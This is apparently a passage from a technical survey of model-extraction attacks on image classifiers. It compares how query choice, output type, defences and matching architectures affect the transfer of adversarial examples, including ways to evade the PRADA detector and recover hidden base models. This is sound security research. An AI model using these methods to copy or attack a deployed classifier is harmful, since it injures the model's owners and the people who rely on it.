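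Better training can improve transfer without any change to the queries. Two of the MNIST attacks used the same FGSM rule and 102,400 queries each. One followed Papernot and colleagues' short, fixed training schedule. The other used training settings chosen by cross-validation and added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Agreement was similar, at 95.1% and 96.0%, but untargeted transfer rose from 56% to 77% and targeted transfer from 11% to 28%. Only the surrogate with dropout had transfer that rose sharply after the seventh round, or 12,800 queries. When transfer levels off, the surrogate may therefore have stopped learning from new answers that could still improve it.

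### Unlabelled data in place of queries

An attacker can also get more from each query by pretraining the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues pretrain on a large pool of unlabelled images and then query the victim in batches, choosing for each batch the images on which the surrogate is least certain. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate with MoCo pretraining agreed with the victim on 71.75% of images after 1,000 queries. With no pretraining and randomly chosen queries, agreement was only 46.54% after 4,000.

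The attacker saves queries but still needs the unlabelled pool, which held 100,000 photographs in the STL-10 test. Zhao and colleagues also report better transfer than five earlier extraction methods, by up to 26 points, but the advantage of pretraining makes it hard to say how much of that gain came from their choice of queries.

The transfer results are all for 2,000 queries, so they show how transfer varies with pretraining but not with query count. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.06$, SimCLR transferred slightly better than MoCo, and the plain autoencoder slightly better than the denoising one, despite lower fidelity in both cases. But SimCLR's lead was only six examples in 10,000, and MoCo was slightly ahead at $\epsilon = 0.03$, so the two are better treated as tied.

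Comparing fidelity with transfer also assumes that both tests used the same victim. Both used the same dataset, number of queries and ResNet-50 surrogate, but the paper names the victim, a VGG-13, only for the fidelity test. A different victim would probably not change the broad pattern, since Zhao and colleagues found similar fidelity across four victim architectures, but it could easily account for a difference as small as the one between SimCLR and MoCo.

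### Choosing among public images

An attacker without images from the victim's domain can use unrelated ones. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) queried victims trained on digits, small photographs and traffic signs with ImageNet pictures, ignoring ImageNet's own labels. Realistic content was essential. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 images of uniform noise gave an agreement of 10.6%, no better than guessing, while 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures gave 63.8%. Agreement rose to 76.8% with 30,000 pictures and 85.0% with all 120,000, so later queries added less.

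Pal and colleagues then tried choosing the pictures more carefully. The K-center method picks pictures whose predicted probabilities differ most from those already queried. DFAL applies DeepFool to each picture, picks those that need the smallest change to cross the surrogate's boundary, and sends them to the victim unaltered. A combined method makes a shortlist with DFAL, then removes near-duplicates with K-center. The table pairs agreement after 30,000 queries with the transfer rate of FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The pairing is approximate because the paper gives one transfer rate per method, not one per query budget.

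| Choice of pictures | MNIST agreement | MNIST transfer | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 transfer | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.4% | 49.8% | 76.8% | 85.8% | 83.8% | 93.4% |
| K-center | 98.0% | 47.8% | 78.3% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| DFAL | 97.8% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| Combined | 98.2% | 53.1% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

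The combined method had the highest agreement on every dataset but never the highest transfer. On MNIST, K-center had higher agreement than random choice at all five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, yet its examples transferred slightly less often. The only large difference in transfer was on MNIST, where DFAL beat random choice by 10 points. This fits the idea that queries near the surrogate's decision boundary are the most useful for an attack, but the advantage didn't recur on the other two datasets. However, a perturbation budget of 0.25 is very large for colour images, and all the transfer rates there are so high that a real difference might not show.

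All four methods transferred better than Pal and colleagues' version of Papernot and colleagues' attack, which scored 40.3% on MNIST, 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and 84.8% on GTSRB. That attack had the benefit of some images from the victim's own domain. Natural images from other domains can evidently support untargeted transfer quite well, although Juuti and colleagues found synthetic queries far better for targeted transfer.

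Queries that use natural pictures are also harder to detect. PRADA, a detector built by Juuti and colleagues, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query in the same class. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, but queries made with a fixed step size produce spikes. On MNIST, PRADA flagged Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic. An attacker could hide the pattern with dummy queries, but in simulations this multiplied the total number of queries by 4 to 11. When Pal and colleagues ran PRADA against their own attack, it raised no alarm in 30,000 queries. Limiting suspicious queries may therefore restrict the kind that helps targeted transfer most, but still allow the attacker to build an accurate copy.

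### Extraction without real data

Some methods use no real images and instead train a second network, the generator, to produce the queries. The attacker sends the generator's images to the victim, trains the surrogate on the victim's outputs, and trains the generator to produce images on which the victim and surrogate disagree. Training the generator by gradient descent requires the victim's gradients, which the attacker doesn't have. DFME, one of the standard methods, estimates them from additional queries, which make up a large share of its total.

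Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, reran several such attacks on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95% accuracy. DFME produced a surrogate with only 40.6% accuracy after 20 million queries. Zhao and colleagues cite 88.1% for the same method and number of queries, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues' own attack reached 94.4% with 100,000 queries. It uses ImageNet pictures from classes whose names resemble the victim's, so a victim that classifies trucks and dogs receives more pictures of vehicles and animals. They also changed how the surrogate trains, so query choice doesn't account for all of the improvement. They measured accuracy and not transfer, so the result mainly matters to someone who wants a working copy.

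Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on generated queries for transfer in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (2022). They argue that earlier generators produce images too far from the decision boundary to show how the victim separates its classes. They give their generator three additional goals: to pull the images towards the surrogate's boundary, to spread them along the boundaries with different classes, and to make them resemble a small set of real photographs. The last goal means the method isn't strictly data-free, though the real set contains only 4,000 pictures of birds or places, which have almost nothing in common with the victim's classes.

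Untargeted PGD examples from their surrogates succeeded about 74–75% of the time against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 that returned only hard labels. Two earlier generator methods, DaST and DDG, achieved 19% and 27%. Knockoff, which queries the target with the real images, achieved 16–17%. The comparison with Knockoff is not quite fair, because it had only 4,000 fixed images to learn from while the generators kept producing new ones.

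Sun and colleagues' ablation, which removed parts of their method one at a time, is better evidence about query choice. With none of the three goals, transfer was 10%. Making the images resemble real photographs raised it only to 25%, also adding either boundary goal raised it to 46–50%, and using all three gave 75%. Every version with a boundary goal also included realism, so the ablation doesn't show how well the boundary goals work without it.

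Increasing the set of real pictures from 1,000 to 5,000 made little difference, but this doesn't test the query budget, because the generator can make any number of queries from the same pictures. Sun and colleagues' plots of transfer during training are a closer test. Transfer from DaST and Knockoff soon stopped rising, while transfer from Sun and colleagues' method kept improving as its generated images stayed close to the boundary. A lack of queries can't explain DaST's plateau, because DaST kept sending new images.

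## Hard labels, probabilities and richer outputs

Sun and colleagues' attack worked well with hard labels alone. Richer outputs might still produce a better surrogate from the same queries, since each output carries more information about the victim.

The top label alone is the least informative output. Top-k scores, the probabilities of the k most likely classes, are more informative, followed by the probabilities of all classes and then the raw scores, or logits. Intermediate features, the numbers that one layer inside the network passes to the next, are the most informative. With ten classes, a label has only ten possible values, while a layer with 64 channels of 16 by 16 values outputs 16,384 numbers per image.

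Raw scores add less to the probabilities than one might expect. The softmax function loses only a constant shared by all $K$ logits, so an attacker can recover each logit's distance from the average logit $\bar z$:

$$z_i - \bar z = \log p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 are recovered as 1, 0 and −1. The missing constant doesn't affect the victim's label or probabilities. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) uses this formula to train some of its surrogates. However, the formula needs precise probabilities, because the logarithm of a probability that the service has rounded to zero is undefined.

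### What a soft label adds

Let $p$ be the victim's probabilities for a query, $q$ the surrogate's, and $y$ the victim's top label. The usual training losses for hard and soft labels are

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_y, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Some researchers replace the soft loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. The two losses differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the surrogate, so they have the same gradients.

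Suppose a victim model outputs logits of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 for classes A, B and C. The input is close to the boundary between A and B, but the hard label is just A. The surrogate also predicts A, but with far too much confidence. The last two rows of the table show the direction each loss pushes the surrogate's logits.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's probabilities | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
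| Surrogate's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Push from the soft label | −0.41 | +0.36 | +0.05 |

The hard label makes the surrogate even more confident in A, which tends to move its boundary further from the input, whereas the soft label correctly moves it closer. To correct the mistake with hard labels, the attacker would need another query on the far side of the target's boundary, labelled B.

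Soft labels also show how the victim's scores change between two inputs. The logarithm of $p_A/p_B$ equals the difference between the two logits, which is 0.1 here and zero on the boundary. Suppose the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.01 and the difference falls to 0.08. The slope along that pixel is then about −2, so brightening it by a further 0.04 should reach the boundary. The victim labels both inputs A, so hard labels give no information about this slope. Attacks depend on these slopes, so soft labels should improve gradient alignment even when they don't change fidelity.

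An attacker with only hard labels can get some of this information from extra queries. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, add a little random noise to a generated image and check whether the victim's label changes. If it does, the image is probably near a boundary. Images that resemble the victim's training data tend to lie further from the boundaries, so the researchers use this test to pick them out. The test needs a second query to get roughly the information that one soft label would have given.

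### The same queries with and without probabilities

Juuti and colleagues compared the two outputs using only natural images, before adding synthetic queries. This nearly isolates the effect of the output type, because the output doesn't influence which images the attacker sends. The table gives transfer rates for surrogates trained on 50 images per class.

| Victim and goal | Hard labels | Probabilities |
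|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 16% | 20% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 48% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 25% | 35% |

For untargeted attacks on traffic signs, probabilities added at most 4 points, but hard labels already gave transfer rates above 90%. Agreement with the victim rose by only 0 to 3 points across the experiments. So on MNIST, probabilities raised untargeted transfer by 17 points with almost no gain in fidelity. Better gradient alignment would explain this result, but Juuti and colleagues didn't measure it.

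On MNIST, probabilities improved untargeted transfer over hard labels only as the number of images grew. With five images per class, transfer was 20% with either output, so the paper's conclusion that probabilities improve transfer in every setup is slightly too strong.

Their other conclusion, that hard labels are enough for an accurate copy, may depend on using images from the victim's own domain. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier attacks using unrelated ImageNet pictures lost up to 30.5% in performance when they had only hard labels. Performance also fell steadily as the victim returned fewer of its top scores. An unrelated picture often resembles several of the victim's classes, but a hard label gives only one. For example, a victim trained on 200 bird species gave one picture a probability of 0.136 for one species and 0.117 for another, and the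 hard label included only the first species.

### When labels do as well or better

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared labels and probabilities without training on any real images. Its generator has a separate branch for each class, and an extra loss encourages it to cover all the classes. The table shows results for an iterated version of FGSM against three victims, including an example digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues deployed on Microsoft's Azure service.

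| Victim | Output | Surrogate accuracy | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Probabilities | 97.82% | 96.36% | 57.22% |
| MNIST network | Labels | 83.95% | 64.61% | 29.18% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Probabilities | 25.15% | 59.71% | 20.22% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Labels | 20.35% | 28.42% | 15.26% |
| Azure example | Probabilities | 79.35% | 96.42% | 50.21% |
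| Azure example | Labels | 90.75% | 98.35% | 71.15% |

Probabilities did better than labels in 15 of the 16 comparisons on the first two victims, which covered four attacks and both goals. On the Azure model, labels did better in all six comparisons. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the Azure model was very simple, so the surrogate trained on probabilities overfitted. Query count may also have mattered, as transfer levelled off after about 2 million queries with probabilities and 20 million with labels. So probabilities may have saved queries even where they produced a worse final surrogate.

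These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the output type. The two versions also used different losses, and the generator learns from the surrogate, so changing the output type changes the later queries. The output type with better transfer also produced the more accurate surrogate for all three victims, whereas fidelity hardly changed in Juuti and colleagues' experiment.

Attacks made with the CIFAR-10 surrogates transfer surprisingly well, given how poorly the surrogates classify. A surrogate trained on the victim's output probabilities was only 25% accurate but achieved 59.71% untargeted transfer, about the same as the 59.18% from a model trained on the victim's own training set without queries. Querying the victim removed the need for that data but gave no clear advantage over having it.

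### Better methods for hard labels

Wang, Li and colleagues try to recover the second-choice classes that a hard label leaves out. They use the surrogate to find the part of a picture that most supports its top class, cover that part with random pixel values, and query the victim again. If the label changes, the new label is another class that the picture resembles. If it stays the same, the surrogate was probably relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training on both versions helps correct this. The method also creates soft labels by averaging the surrogate's probabilities over several randomly covered copies of an unlabelled picture, which reduces overfitting.

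After 30,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 82.1% of test images, compared with at most 76.7% for earlier methods. When the surrogate had the victim's architecture, PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 transferred 76.6% of the time, compared with at most 63.6% for earlier methods. Removing the covering step reduced surrogate accuracy from 80.5% to 76.1%, and removing the averaged soft labels reduced it to 79.0%. The transfer test didn't include surrogates trained on the victim's probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage of probabilities the method recovers.

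Hard labels also make it difficult for DFME to estimate gradients, because it relies on small shifts in the victim's probabilities and a small change to a query usually doesn't change the label. Sanyal and colleagues therefore train the generator using the surrogate's gradients. They also make its images resemble a set of guide images, which can be computer-drawn shapes or photographs of unrelated objects. Their victim was a CIFAR-10 network with 95.59% accuracy, and the table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

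| Guide images | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

Hard labels with the most varied photographs gave a slightly better copy than probabilities with drawn shapes. The gap between the two outputs shrank from nearly 7 points with drawn shapes to 2 with those photographs. The larger gap overstates the value of probabilities, because the surrogates trained on them had a budget of 20 million queries instead of 8 million and used a loss based on the recovered logits. With the ordinary KL loss, probabilities and drawn shapes gave 88.40%, so the choice of loss accounts for almost 3 of the 7 points. Sanyal and colleagues did not measure agreement or transfer.

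The attack method can affect transfer more than the type of output the victim returns. Sun and colleagues' method beat DaST by about 56 points when both had only hard labels, while probabilities added 17 points in Juuti and colleagues' comparison, although the victims and attacks differed. Comparing a new label-only attack with an older attack that uses probabilities therefore shows little about how much the probabilities help.

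### Surrogates trained on intermediate features

Some systems run the first layers of a network on a small device and the rest on a remote server. The device sends its intermediate features, which an ordinary prediction interface doesn't return, over a connection that an attacker may be able to intercept. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on such features in *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*. An attacker with these features has more access than in the other extraction attacks in this report, but still doesn't have the victim's weights.

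The features arrive as one long list of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out their original arrangement. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have related values, which leaves a regular pattern in the correlations between entries of the list. In tests on several networks, this pattern revealed the correct width every time with 512 images. The attacker then adds layers to the surrogate so that its own features have the same shape, and trains it with a combined loss:

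$$L = \alpha\,\lVert f_e(x) - g_e(x)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,L_{\text{out}}$$

Here $f_e(x)$ and $g_e(x)$ are the victim's and surrogate's features, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the hard-label or soft-label loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, both 0.5 in the main setup. If the attacker can't see the victim's output, $L_{\text{out}}$ uses the true labels.

Rossolini and colleagues trained the surrogates on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked other images. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, intermediate features raised transfer from 61% to 96%. They also tested GFCS, an attack that uses the surrogate's gradients to choose queries to the victim while crafting each example. Its success against a ResNet-56 rose from 69% to 96% at an $L_2$ budget of 1.

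In these query-assisted attacks, surrogates trained on features and true labels, without any of the victim's outputs, nearly always beat surrogates trained only on the victim's full scores. The lead was about 20 points after more than 50 queries. This is plausibly because the input gradient passes through the early layers, and the features show directly what those layers compute. The advantage might be smaller with more data, since 5,000 images are few for training a network from scratch and probably left the output-only surrogates quite weak.

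### Rounding, truncating and perturbing outputs

If richer outputs help an attacker, a model owner might try to make them less informative by rounding the scores or returning fewer of them. Rounding removes little of the information that matters near a boundary. In the three-class example, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which still shows that the input is close to the boundary with B. But a confident answer of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 becomes 1, 0 and 0, the same as a hard label. Returning only the top two scores also preserves the comparison between A and B, while returning only the top label removes it.

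In Juuti and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the most drastic of these truncations reduced untargeted transfer by 17 points but agreement by at most 3. An owner who checked only agreement would have thought the truncation almost useless.

Some defences perturb the probabilities instead. Adaptive misinformation mixes in answers from a model built to be wrong when the victim's top probability is low, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Prediction poisoning alters the probabilities to push the surrogate's training in as wrong a direction as possible. Wang, Li and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 against attackers who saw only the resulting top label. The table gives accuracies at the strongest settings they tried.

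| Defence | Victim | Knockoff surrogate | *Black-Box Dissector* surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% |
| Prediction poisoning | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% |

Both defences greatly reduced the accuracy of the older attack's surrogate, but prediction poisoning hardly affected the newer attack's. Much of the protection therefore came from a weakness in the older attack. The victim also lost some accuracy. The test didn't measure transfer, which may have fallen by less than accuracy did, since quite inaccurate surrogates have transferred well in other experiments.

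None of the studies discussed here measured both fidelity and transfer under rounding, partial truncation or perturbation. However, a defence that never changes the top label can remove at most the advantage that probabilities gave over labels, because the attacker can ignore the altered probabilities and train on the labels. On MNIST, such a defence would still have left Juuti and colleagues' attacker with 48% untargeted transfer.

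## Matching the victim's architecture

The attacker chooses the architecture of the surrogate, even though the model owner controls how much information is in each answer used to train it. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture can use it for the surrogate too, in the hope that the surrogate's gradients will then be closer to the victim's.

A surrogate can match its victim's architecture in several ways. The strictest match is the same design, with the same types, number and sizes of layers. A looser match is a network from the same family, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which stack similar blocks to different depths. A surrogate may also match the victim only in capacity, which is how complicated a function it can represent. Researchers often measure capacity by counting layers or weights, but the two counts can rank networks differently. One network tested below has three layers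 and 1.09 million weights, while another has five layers and 0.49 million. The surrogate and victim may also share a pretrained base, meaning both started training from the same published weights. This requires most of their layers to match, but networks with identical designs can still start from unrelated weights.

An identical architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. Katzir and Elovici found low transfer rates between networks that differed only in their random initialization. To measure the benefit of a match, an experimenter has to compare matching and non-matching surrogates of the same victim.

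### Two tests on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues made this comparison on one MNIST victim. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. They trained nine surrogates, each with 150 starting images and six rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation, which took 9,600 queries per surrogate. The table shows the number of filters or units in each layer and how often FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.4$ fooled the victim.

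| Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Surrogate accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 64 | 200, 200 (same design as victim) | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| 32, 64 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| 32, 64 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| 32 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| 32 | 200, 200, with sigmoid units | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| 32 | 1,000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| none | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |
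| none | 1,000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| none | 1,000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |

Papernot and colleagues conclude that architecture has a limited effect, which fairly describes the five non-matching convolutional surrogates, whose transfer rates are within 5 points of each other. Replacing ReLU with the smoother sigmoid function changed transfer by only 1.4 points. But the matching surrogate beat the best of the others by 10 points, and the surrogates without convolutional layers were 21 to 32 points behind the matching one. The conclusion makes more sense given that they were asking whether an attacker who can't see the architecture can still succeed. Such an attacker can also compensate with a larger perturbation, since the transfer rates of the non-matching surrogates eventually levelled off between 72% and 80%.

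The matching surrogate was also the most accurate, so its advantage might come from having learned the task better. After two rounds it was the least accurate of the nine, at 30.5%, but the paper gives transfer rates only after six, so it doesn't show whether matching the architecture helps before the surrogate has learned the task. Papernot and colleagues also report that surrogates with lower transfer had fewer pixels where their gradient usually had the same sign as the victim's, which suggests that matching the architecture helps by improving gradient alignment.

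Juuti and colleagues trained MNIST victims with five designs and attacked each with surrogates of all five. The one-layer design is a linear classifier, and the two-layer design adds 200 hidden units. The other three designs put one, two or three convolutional layers before the hidden units. They trained each surrogate with the victim's training settings and seven rounds of synthetic queries. They report each transfer rate as a relative change from the matching surrogate's rate. The next table converts these changes into approximate transfer rates for an untargeted iterated attack with a budget of 64/255.

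| Victim | 1-layer surrogate | 2-layer surrogate | 3-layer surrogate | 4-layer surrogate | 5-layer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99% | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | 65% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | 78% | 40% | 37% |
| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 16% |

Juuti and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 mismatches significantly reduced transfer. Two of those reductions were negligible, at under 1% of the rate for matching architectures, but the other 17 were each about a quarter of that rate or more. A linear surrogate achieved a 10% transfer rate against the four-layer victim, close to the 7.5% that random noise achieved against victims of that design.

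Testing every combination also shows that the benefit of matching doesn't come from one surrogate being better against all victims. The two-layer surrogate was among the best against the one- and two-layer victims and among the worst against the convolutional ones. The victim's own design also mattered, since every surrogate fooled the linear victim more than half the time, while none fooled the five-layer victim more than 17% of the time.

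Fidelity followed a different pattern. Surrogates with more layers than the victim nearly always agreed with it at least as often as the matching surrogate did, while those with fewer layers agreed less. Juuti and colleagues explain this using statistical learning theory, in which a model with too little capacity can't reproduce a more complicated one. Adding layers can therefore raise fidelity while reducing transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same effect on fidelity. When the victim was SimpleNet, their best copy using the much larger ResNet-34 agreed with the victim more often than a SimpleNet copy did.

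The results of the two digit experiments agree more closely than their conclusions do. In both, leaving out convolutional layers when the victim had them reduced transfer the most, and a surrogate that exactly matched the victim's architecture did best or nearly best. The experiments differ mainly in the size of the effect. Juuti and colleagues' four-layer victim is close to the design that Papernot and colleagues attacked. Against it, the convolutional surrogate with too few layers had a transfer rate 25% lower than the matching surrogate's, and the surrogates without convolutions had rates 58% and 72% lower. The corresponding reductions in Papernot and colleagues' table are 13–19% and 28–43%.

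The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Papernot and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.4 instead of about 0.25, and a larger budget makes up for some of the error in the perturbation's direction. They also used a single-step attack, which is less likely than an iterated one to exploit quirks of the surrogate's architecture. Juuti and colleagues copied training settings from the victim, which may also have contributed because those settings would tend to suit a matching surrogate best.

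Extra queries can sometimes make up for a mismatched architecture. Against the logistic regression hosted by Amazon, adversarial examples from a logistic surrogate at first transferred more often than those from a neural one. This difference had disappeared by 6,400 queries, although both transfer rates were by then close to the maximum.

### Five surrogates of one ResNet

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report a much larger advantage for a matching surrogate, on colour photographs. Their victim was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with 92.18% accuracy. They attacked it with five surrogates trained side by side on the same hard labels. One was also a ResNet-34, and the others came from four other families of convolutional networks. All five started from ImageNet weights.

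The attacker could query 30,000 ImageNet pictures. Jindal and colleagues set aside 3,000 for validation and sent the rest in ten batches. They chose the first batch at random. For later batches, one version of the attack chose the pictures on which the five surrogates disagreed most. If $v_i$ is the share of surrogates that assign a picture to class $i$, its score is

$$H = -\sum_i v_i \log v_i$$

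The score is zero when all five surrogates give the same label and highest when each gives a different one. A second version applied the same formula to the surrogates' averaged probabilities. After the queries ran out, the surrogates could train further on unqueried pictures that they all labelled the same way with high confidence.

The transfer rates below are for PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | Weights | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transfer |
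|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (same design as victim) | 21.8 million | 74.21% | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 million | 80.55% | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.1 million | 87.61% | 87.12% | 54.81% |
| MobileNetV3 | 5.5 million | 79.53% | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 63.93% | 64.31% | 59.66% |

The matching surrogate had the second-lowest fidelity, but its transfer rate was 26 points higher than any other surrogate's. EfficientNet agreed with the victim 12 points more often than the matching surrogate, but its transfer rate was 43 points lower. AlexNet had the lowest fidelity and still transferred better than EfficientNet and MobileNet. The correlation between fidelity and transfer across the five surrogates was −0.18, although five models are too few to conclude much about the general relationship.

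Fidelity again seems to depend more on how capable the surrogate's architecture is than on whether it matches the victim's. Jindal and colleagues also attacked ResNet-34 victims trained on three other datasets. The matching surrogate never had the highest fidelity; EfficientNet did on three of the four datasets and DenseNet on the other. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet aren't valid copies of the victim because these models learn different decision boundaries. That would explain the result, but the researchers inferred it from the transfer rates and didn't compare the boundaries directly.

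### How far to trust the result

One weakness of this experiment, too small to change its main finding, is that the fidelity and transfer figures may come from different stages of training. The accuracy and fidelity figures are the highest each surrogate reached, but the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates are about a percentage point less accurate in a separate table of attack results.

The way Jindal and colleagues count transfer is also unclear. They count failures that the victim and surrogate share. PGD reduced the accuracy of the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates to zero, so every victim failure should be shared. But the victim's error rates were 99.4% and 75.6%, 2 and 4 points above the published transfer rates. The matching surrogate leads by 24 to 26 points on either measure.

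It is harder to tell whether the match caused this lead, because there was only one victim architecture and ResNet-34 might be a good surrogate for any victim. Results for earlier extraction methods, which Jindal and colleagues copied from the *Black-Box Dissector* paper, provide a partial check. That paper tested the same two surrogate architectures. The ACTIVETHIEF attack appears twice, once with K-center and once picking the pictures on which the surrogate is least certain.

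| Extraction method | ResNet-34 surrogate | DenseNet surrogate | Advantage of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVETHIEF, K-center | 57.44% | 60.72% | −3.3 points |
| ACTIVETHIEF, least certain | 63.56% | 62.05% | +1.5 points |
| *Black-Box Dissector* | 76.63% | 66.96% | +9.7 points |
| *Army of Thieves* | 97.64% | 71.64% | +26.0 points |

A matching architecture made little difference for either version of ACTIVETHIEF, and with K-center, DenseNet did better than the matching architecture. The matching K-center surrogate has a published fidelity of 75.71%, slightly higher than the 75.33% of Jindal and colleagues' matching surrogate, but its transfer rate is 40 points lower. Neither architecture nor fidelity can explain that difference, which counts against the idea that a match helps only when the surrogate has learned the victim well.

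A shared pretrained base might help explain any advantage from matching the victim's architecture. *Army of Thieves* started its surrogates from ImageNet weights but doesn't state whether the victim started from them too. If it did, the ResNet-34 surrogate was probably the only one of the five to share both the victim's design and its starting weights. The victim trained to classify 200 bird species reached 77% accuracy, which would be surprising on such a small dataset without pretraining. The evidence that the CIFAR-10 victim was pretrained is weaker, and 200 passes through its training data could have moved its weights far from their starting values.

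Better queries seem less likely to be the main cause, because they should have helped both surrogates. DenseNet's transfer was only 5 points above the *Black-Box Dissector* figure, while ResNet-34's was 21 points above it. The paper presents the 21-point gap as its headline improvement over previous work, but differences in starting weights, victims or counting rules could account for some of it.

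Jindal and colleagues also ran an attack that doesn't query the victim. It uses ready-made networks, trained on ImageNet, that turn ordinary images into adversarial ones. Of the two they tried, the one trained against a ResNet reduced the victim's accuracy to 53.8%, and the one trained against a DenseNet reduced it to 60.6%. Matching the victim's family may therefore have lowered accuracy by up to 7 points. Attacks using the stolen models reduced accuracy to 0.6% with the ResNet-34 and 24.4% with the DenseNet, so extraction seems to have helped a good deal, assuming the perturbation budgets were similar.

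### Sharing the victim's pretrained base

Many classifiers reuse the early layers of a public model. The developer adds new final layers and trains only those, or also adjusts some of the old ones. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of the starting weights and the architecture in this setting, but only for accuracy and fidelity.

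They first showed that an attacker can often work out which public model a victim came from, even if the victim returns only hard labels. With 100 queries based on ordinary photographs, they identified the base model in all 126 tests, compared with 65% when the queries were based on random noise. It is therefore realistic to assume that an attacker knows the base model of some victims.

Chen and colleagues then copied four CIFAR-10 victims, built on AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and VGG-19, using CIFAR-100 images as queries. For each victim, they trained surrogates built on each of the four bases, plus one with the victim's exact architecture but no pretrained weights. With 10,000 queries or more, the surrogate with the victim's base had higher fidelity than those with other bases, and clearly higher fidelity than the one without pretrained weights. It still did fairly well when its final layers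 differed from the victim's.

The surrogate without pretrained weights was at a disadvantage because it lacked both the victim's base and general features learned from photographs. The surrogates built on other bases are a fairer comparison because they had such general features.

A shared base should also improve transfer. If both models keep the same early layers, their input gradients pass through the same calculations, which should improve gradient alignment. A change that gives an image of a dog the internal features of a truck is also likely to fool any final layers trained on those features. Rossolini and colleagues improved transfer by imitating the victim's intermediate features, which also suggests that shared features help. Chen and colleagues cite research in which adversarial examples transferred more easily when the victim was a fine-tuned public model.

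A shared pretrained base may explain why results on small networks differ so much from results on photographs. Juuti and colleagues trained all their victims and surrogates from scratch. They point out that earlier attacks on more complicated datasets used pretrained models for both victim and surrogate, and benefited from the correlation between them. A study that uses pretrained models without checking whether they share a base could therefore overstate the value of a matching architecture.

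Owners can make the base harder to identify. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped and resized each input before classifying it, correct identifications fell from 21 of 21 to 13, but the victims' average accuracy also fell from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining the victims so that their internal features differed from the public model's reduced identifications to 7 of 21, with accuracy at 79.1%, slightly above the original 77.5%. Retraining might also reduce transfer, because it changes the features the two models share, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

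### What leaked weights add to the architecture

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) measured transfer with the architecture held fixed. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and recovers some of the victim's weights through a hardware side channel, a physical effect in a shared computer's memory that reveals information about stored data. This isn't extraction through the prediction interface, because the attacker never sees the victim's answers. The study does show how much a matching architecture helps transfer without knowledge of the weights.

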